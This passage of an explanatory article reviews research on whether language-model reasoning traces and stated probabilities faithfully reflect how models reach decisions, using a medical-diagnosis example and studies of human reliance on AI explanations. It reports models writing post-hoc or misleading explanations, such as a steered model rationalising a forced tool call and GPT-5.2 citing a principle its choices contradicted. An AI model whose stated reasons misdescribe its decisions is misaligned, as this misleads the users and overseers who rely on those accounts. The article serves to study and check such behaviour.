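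Scalena and colleagues describe commitment as a sharp boundary, whereas the maze study found a gradual process. The two studies used different tasks and also defined commitment differently. Scalena and colleagues looked for the largest jump in confidence, and the maze study looked for the last change of preference. The timing was similar for gpt-oss-20b, which both studies tested. On average, it reached its boundary 43% to 68% of the way through its reasoning, depending on the task, and the maze study's figure was 49%. Gemma 4 26B often reached its boundary after only 13% to 23% of its reasoning. The boundary figures exclude questions that the models could answer correctly without any reasoning, on which they might commit even earlier.

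Question difficulty matters too. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They predicted each final answer partway through the reasoning by using a probe, by forcing the model to answer, and by giving the text so far to another language model. On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the model reading the text reached similar accuracy only later. On one history question, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability above 0.90 from the first step, but DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

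Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning. They measure it by the difference in how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy change during the reasoning, so 0 means they change at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on general knowledge but 0.012 on graduate-level science. The gap between the two subjects was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

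Second thoughts in the text are partly informative. On general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about half as many reconsiderations and sudden realizations per step when the probe was confident throughout. But these didn't consistently come just before or after a change in the probe's prediction. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often hedged and rechecked its work after its answer had settled. A "wait" may therefore indicate a difficult question without marking when the model's decision changes.

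*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) covers nine open models and seven sets of questions, and reports that the most common mismatch was reasoning that continued after the model had committed to an answer. If diagnoses follow this pattern, a model will often decide routine cases before it writes a probability, and will decide more as it writes when a case is hard.

An explanation written after a model has settled on an answer can still be sound. *Drop the Act* (2026) distinguishes when a model commits to an answer from whether its reasoning is valid, since a valid proof can include a long restatement after the answer has settled, while an invalid proof can end as soon as the answer settles. If a model writes a probability of 0.30 after committing to a diagnosis, that probability may still justify the diagnosis.

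### Why early commitment leaves room for the text to matter

A commitment point describes what happens when the model continues its own text, so it doesn't show whether editing that text would change the decision. A model may favour the same diagnosis throughout an ordinary draft, but switch if someone inserts a sentence saying that the decisive test was negative.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that five small models without special training in reasoning had an answer before they wrote their reasoning. The models usually didn't need the reasoning to reach that answer, but different reasoning could still override it. One task was to spot anachronisms in statements about history. A probe could predict the models' final answers almost perfectly before they wrote any reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most a fifth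 of the answers, but replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers.

The maze study tested the influence of text in two ways. In the first, the researchers combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different move. Over 396 such pairs, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much they transplanted, and gave the move it had originally made for that prompt less than 0.17. Even the first tenth of the reasoning was enough to produce this shift. Early reasoning mostly describes the grid, so the transplanted text may have changed the move by giving the model wrong information about its position, rather than reasons for a particular move.

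In the second test, the researchers inserted a single sentence claiming that, on another look at the grid, the model's second choice was the correct move. They then forced it to choose. The more strongly the model already favoured its final move, the less often it switched:

| Probability of the final move before the insertion | Switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
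| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the inserted sentence mattered. But the model had to choose immediately and couldn't check the claim against the grid. Given more time, it might have rejected the claim, as reasoning models sometimes do with errors that researchers insert into their drafts.

Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics, either before or after the commitment boundary. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary and forced an answer there, the model gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, it gave its original answer in 95%. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

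They call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. That is too strong for the last result, in which changing the later text altered 28% of the answers. When a probe detected that gpt-oss-20b had settled on an answer to a mathematics problem, ending the reasoning there saved 39% of the tokens but reduced accuracy to 89% of its original level.

The text can also lead two runs of the same case toward different decisions, as in Smolin and Wilder's experiment with separate passages of reasoning. A model that would diagnose the disease halfway through one passage might not do so halfway through another.

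### Information that a probe can read but the model may not use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but it doesn't show that the decision depends on that information. For example, if a patient's record includes their age, a probe may be able to read the age from the activations whether or not it affects the model's diagnosis. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the decision changes.

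In the maze study, such changes had little effect. The researchers could predict how decided the model was from its activations at the last 12 tokens before each forced choice, with a correlation of 0.771, although the length of the reasoning alone gave a correlation of 0.644. When they added a pattern of activity associated with a particular move, the model made that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than when they added a random pattern of the same size. Replacing all the activations at these tokens in one layer with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

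These edits were much smaller than the text edits. A transplant replaced all the reasoning up to that point, whereas the activation edits affected at most 12 tokens, and the model could still use the prompt and the rest of its reasoning. The researchers also had no edit known to work on this model, so they couldn't check whether their method was strong enough. They don't conclude that the model doesn't use the information at these tokens.

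Editing activations has also changed other kinds of decisions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two small reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service. Probes predicted the choice with high accuracy before the models wrote any reasoning. The researchers then added or subtracted the average difference in activations between calling a tool and not calling one, both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. At the strongest setting, this changed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the set of questions and the direction of the change. Using a pattern from an unrelated task did not change any decisions.

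When the edit caused a decision, the models often wrote reasons for it. In one case, a user asked for a children's song, and the only available tool was a volume control. Without the edit, the model wrote that it couldn't play the song. With the edit, it wrote that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. A user reading this reasoning couldn't tell what had caused the decision.

Cox and colleagues often changed the answers of their five models with edits of this kind, but had little success with the one reasoning model they tried. Editing a model where its decision is easiest to read may also work poorly. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that the features that predict a reasoning model's later behaviour differ from those researchers usually edit.

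In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong result in an earlier step of some of them. A probe could tell the problems with planted errors from the clean ones almost perfectly, but the models' text gave hardly any sign of the error. The four versions that answered without extended reasoning never hedged. When models had to state their confidence, they gave one of two values, and the error rate was about the same for both.

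But the probe didn't predict which planted errors would spoil the final answer. It ranked a spoiled problem above an unspoiled one about half the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers had the model redo the corrupted step, the probe raised far fewer alarms, but the answers didn't become correspondingly more accurate. Goel and colleagues therefore claim only that the information is readable, not that the models use it. The evidence on spoiled answers also comes from few problems. The percentages imply 86 problems per model, and those four versions solved at most 31% of them when no error was planted, so planted errors could have spoiled at most about 27 answers per model.

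A probe's failure is as hard to interpret as its success. Boppana and colleagues found that simple probes reading one token at a time predicted final answers hardly better than chance, while probes combining many tokens did well on the same models. If a probe doesn't detect a probability of disease in a model's activations, the model may still encode one in a form the probe can't read.

### From a maze to a diagnosis

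The maze study covers one model and one fixed layout, so its results may not generalize even to other mazes. The work it builds on, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), used grids from 7 to 15 cells wide with varying numbers of walls. Scalena and colleagues didn't test tasks with tools or long series of actions, where a commitment point may look different or not exist.

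A maze also differs from a diagnosis in that the model can see the maze's true state. Any uncertainty that the probes find therefore comes from the model or the probes themselves, and a model could play perfectly without using probabilities. A doctor remains uncertain even after reading the record perfectly, and a good decision has to depend on that uncertainty.

Testing the 0.30 the model wrote for the patient in the same way would require a probe for the model's internal estimate of the risk. Researchers could train the probe on cases with known outcomes, but it might then learn to predict the disease from the record instead of reading the model's own estimate. They would also have to check whether the 0.30 appears before or after the commitment point, and whether changing the internal estimate changes both the written number and the diagnosis. If only the diagnosis changed, the written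 number would come from something else.

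## What a user can check with the stated numbers

A doctor who sees the diagnosis, the probability of 0.30 and the costs of 5 and 1 can run several checks without reading the model's activations, which most users can't do. Some need only a calculator and a chat window. Some checks test a single decision, while others test the model's *policy*, the pattern of its decisions across many patients, and need a log of past cases. The case counts in the table are rough estimates for the patient example.

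| Check | Tests | Access needed | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the choice | One decision | The stated numbers | 1 |
| Find where the choice flips | One decision | The stated numbers | 1 |
| Ask for the numbers again | One decision | New conversations with the same record | 1, asked five times |
| Edit a number and rerun | One decision | A way to change the model's own text | 1, run ten times per version |
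| Compare stated and inferred costs | The policy | Past probabilities and choices | 30 near the threshold |
| Compare forecasts with outcomes | The policy | Past probabilities and true diagnoses | 200 with similar probabilities |

### Checking one decision

The doctor first recomputes the expected losses, which are 0.7 with the diagnosis and 1.5 without it, so the stated numbers support the diagnosis. If the model had advised against it, the model would have either miscalculated or used something other than these numbers. A match is only weak evidence that the model used them, since many other probabilities lead to the same diagnosis.

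The doctor can then work out how far each number would have to move to change the choice, and so which numbers are worth disputing. If a missed case is 5 times as bad as a false alarm, the choice flips at a probability of 0.17. If the probability is 0.30, the choice flips when a missed case is 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor who thinks a missed case is only twice as bad should reject the diagnosis even if the 0.30 is right. These thresholds come from the formula, and the model itself may switch at different values.

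A user can check whether the probability is stable by asking for it again in a fresh conversation. In Yamin and colleagues' medical tests, repeated reports had a standard deviation of about 0.10. If this model's reports vary that much around 0.30, about 9% will fall below 0.17 and imply the opposite decision. Averaging five reports cuts the typical error to about 0.045.

The doctor should ask for the probability without a recommendation. If the average then drops to 0.12, the model may have written 0.30 to fit a diagnosis it was already likely to give. If the average stays at 0.30, the number may still be wrong, because a model that has learned something false about a symptom will make the same error every time.

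The doctor can test whether the number influences the choice by repeating the earlier edits to 0.10 and 0.60. Only the edit to 0.10 should reverse the diagnosis. Because models generate text partly at random, the doctor should run each version about ten times. If the original diagnosis falls from ten runs to none, the effect is clear, but a fall from ten to seven could be chance. Editing the number can't reveal other influences on the decision, so the doctor should also edit the record, for example by deleting the note about another doctor's suspicion.

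Few doctors can do the first kind of edit properly, because it requires an open model or a developer's interface that lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply. In an ordinary chat, the doctor can only send a message such as "assume the probability is 0.10". If the model then changes its decision, it may just be following that instruction, so the change doesn't show that its own estimate of 0.30 affected its original decision.

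### Checking many decisions

A model can pass all these checks for one patient and still weigh errors badly in general. To test the stated weights, the doctor needs past cases in which they affect the decision. If a missed diagnosis counts as five times as bad as a false one, the model should diagnose every patient with a stated probability above 0.17. Suppose the log contains 30 patients with stated probabilities between 0.17 and 0.40, and the model diagnosed only four of them. Those choices imply a ratio much lower than 5, which is the kind of mismatch that Yamin and colleagues found.

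Patients with a stated probability of 0.02 or 0.95 don't help distinguish the two ratios, because both lead to the same decision. If one patient in ten falls in the useful range, a user needs about 300 records to find 30 of them. The check also can't distinguish unusual utilities from biased probabilities, such as those of a model that halves its estimates before reporting them.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal that bias, but it takes many cases because chance has a large effect on small groups. If 20 patients each have a true risk of 30%, anywhere from 10% to 50% of them may be ill. With 200 such patients, the share will usually be between 24% and 36%. The hospital also has to follow up the patients whom the model didn't diagnose, or it will count missed cases as healthy. Once the log includes outcomes, the hospital can run the sufficiency test too.

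People can learn to correct a biased probability if they get enough feedback. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) had 200 people judge whether a simulated AI was right, using only its stated confidence. They were told the answer after each of 50 trials. When the AI was overconfident, people judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, they improved from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them never learned the pattern.

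Doctors would probably need more than fifty cases. The simulated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have scored 97%, and the feedback was immediate. Doctors may wait months for outcomes and never see some of them.

### Predicting what the model will do next

An explanation can also help an observer predict the model's other decisions. Suppose the explanation attributes the patient's probability of 0.30 mainly to age. A colleague who reads it should expect a lower probability, and perhaps no diagnosis, for a similar patient who is thirty years younger. If the model's decisions don't depend on age in this way, the explanation misdescribed its criteria. *Simulatability* is the degree to which an observer can predict a model's behavior. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned it into a score, *normalized simulatability gain*, in *A Positive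 Case for Faithfulness*.

The score was designed to replace an older test that plants hints in prompts. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added such hints and checked whether models mentioned them. For example, a prompt might say that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer and its explanation doesn't mention the professor, the explanation is unfaithful.

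This test produces evidence only when a hint changes the answer, and hints rarely change the answers of recent leading models. In an online summary of their paper, Mayne and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem". They write that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore the hints reliably and that Anthropic, its developer, retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that ignores a hint such as a professor's opinion may still give a misleading account of how it used a patient's age.

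The newer score involves two models. The *reference model* answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The *predictor model* sees that question and answer, together with a second patient who differs from the first in one or two features. It predicts the reference model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If A is the share of correct predictions, the score is

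$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised A from 72.50% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 of a possible 27.50 percentage points, or a score of 34.7%. A score of 100% would mean that the explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative score would mean that they made it worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which covered three diseases, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, both cases in a pair came from real records, because editing a record can produce a medically impossible patient. Five models served as predictors. Scores ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table's last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, which Mayne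 and colleagues call "highly misleading" unfaithfulness.

| | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Score | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

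GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation when it decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women. The moral dilemmas had the lowest average score of the seven datasets (6.0%, against 42.8% for diabetes), and for all the Gemma models, the explanations made predictions on these dilemmas worse.

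The label "highly misleading" is somewhat too strong, because the share includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong anyway. The definition doesn't require them to have been right before they read the explanation. Some errors also occur because the reference models vary their answers to the same question, but this randomness explains only a minority of the shortfall. For Gemma 3 27B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 91.0%, whereas predictors scored 34.9% with the explanations.

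### What a higher score shows

Part of the gain comes from the predictors wrongly expecting a change less often. When the reference model gave the same answer to both cases, they made this error 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% with it. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy with explanations is the better guide to faithfulness. But an explanation that only made the first answer look firm could also reduce these errors.

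Mayne and colleagues also swapped in an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Averaged over the top three models in each family, the models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the scores were 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The evidence for that is good, but most of the gain doesn't depend on such knowledge, because borrowed explanations produced most of it too.

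The models labelled their confidence high, medium or low. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points when confidence was high and 4.5 points when it was low, although the high-confidence answers were correct less often (57.3% against 67.8%). The models rarely chose "low". For the commercial models, high confidence was a better sign that the explanation would predict behaviour than that the answer was right, but the pattern was inconsistent among the small open models.

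Simulatability is a behavioural test by the standards in the first section, so it can't show that the stated reasons helped produce the decision, and Mayne and colleagues don't claim that it does. They tested reasons given in words, not numerical probabilities and utilities. A hospital could test the numbers in the same way, because they indicate how close a decision was to changing. A small change to the record should be more likely to overturn a diagnosis with a stated probability of 0.30 than one at 0.95.

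The hospital would have a colleague predict the model's decisions for similar patients, with and without the numbers. If the numbers changed a fifth of the predictions and raised accuracy by 9.5 points, as the explanations did for GPT-5.2, about 170 pairs of predictions would usually be enough to detect the improvement.

### People who read a model's reasons

Explanations may help people less than they helped Mayne and colleagues' predictor models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanation of its answer to a related question raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the answer they were predicting.

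In earlier experiments with GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people spot wrong answers. They gave high-school graduates science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them, along with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

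| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, seeing the full reasoning made people accept more correct answers and no more wrong ones, and it led to the same overall accuracy as seeing arguments for and against (60.4%). These results are more favorable to reasoning than the paper's conclusion that it persuades people without informing them. People who saw the two-sided arguments judged wrong answers most accurately, but each group judged only about 100 of those, so the seven-point difference from the group that saw no explanation could be chance.

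People's ratings were a poor guide to where an explanation came from. A different model wrote the one-sided argument after seeing the answer, yet people found it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached that answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the AI's own reasoning.

The layout of the reasoning also affects how well people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people correct solutions and solutions with a planted error, in six formats. People slightly preferred a plan followed by its execution to plain step-by-step text, but they located 57.1% of the errors in the planned version and 95.5% in the plain text. They also raised more false alarms with the planned version (19.2% against 7.7%). When the solution was split into smaller problems, people located 90.5% of the errors, so structure alone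 doesn't explain the difference. A neat table of probabilities and utility scores may therefore look easier to check than it is.

Readers have most trouble noticing what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one piece of AI reasoning about a moral scenario. Participants flagged an error in 69.0% of the texts that contradicted themselves but only 39.4% of those that skipped an important step. They also flagged an error in 15.5% of the texts that had none. When the wording was confident, participants were less likely to detect errors, but how much they said they trusted the system did not change.

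An unfaithful explanation would probably be even harder to catch than a missing step. Park and colleagues' readers could in principle notice a missing step because it left a gap in the argument. If the model based its diagnosis on another doctor's note but wrote a complete argument from the patient's age and symptoms, there would be no such gap.

### People who see a model's probabilities

Seeing an AI's predicted probabilities may help people reject its wrong advice more than explanations do. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people avoided 37.5% of the AI's errors when they saw its probabilities and 16.2% when they saw explanations from a language model. Overall accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 60.5% across the kinds of AI support, but the differences were not significant, so the advantage of probabilities is uncertain. A policy that automated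 some of the decisions would have reached 69.5% accuracy.

A probability helps only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones in the cases where people need it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied expert trivia players who answered first and then saw suggestions from two AI teammates, with confidence scores and reasons. When the players and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. One question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence after an arithmetic mistake, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%.

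The players kept their first answer, nitrogen. Teams generally did better with AI help than without it, and explanations that cited specific clues from the question made players more likely to give up a wrong answer. But when one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other AI was right, the players did not switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. A doctor who already suspects the disease may likewise take the model's 0.30 as confirmation without checking it.

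Making the probabilities more accurate may not change how much people trust them. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people forecasts of rain and loan repayment from an ordinary neural network. Calibrating the forecasts didn't affect reported trust. People's decisions followed the forecasts more closely when the researchers also adjusted the displayed numbers to offset the way people misjudge probabilities, such as by showing a higher number for an event that was already likely. A hospital that did this would influence decisions more effectively, but it would no longer be showing the model's estimate.

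More detailed displays of uncertainty can also discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them detect errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations between pieces of information led people to click fewer links and search the web less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, and that the type of explanation made no difference.

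None of these experiments showed people a model's utility scores. Errors in utilities may be harder to notice than errors in probabilities, because no later event can show that a missed case was five times as bad as a false alarm. The doctor has to compare that ratio with the priorities of the patient and the hospital. In a study by He and colleagues, experts corrected a model's decisions by editing weights, but those weights described what makes a loan likely to be approved, not how good or bad the approval would be.
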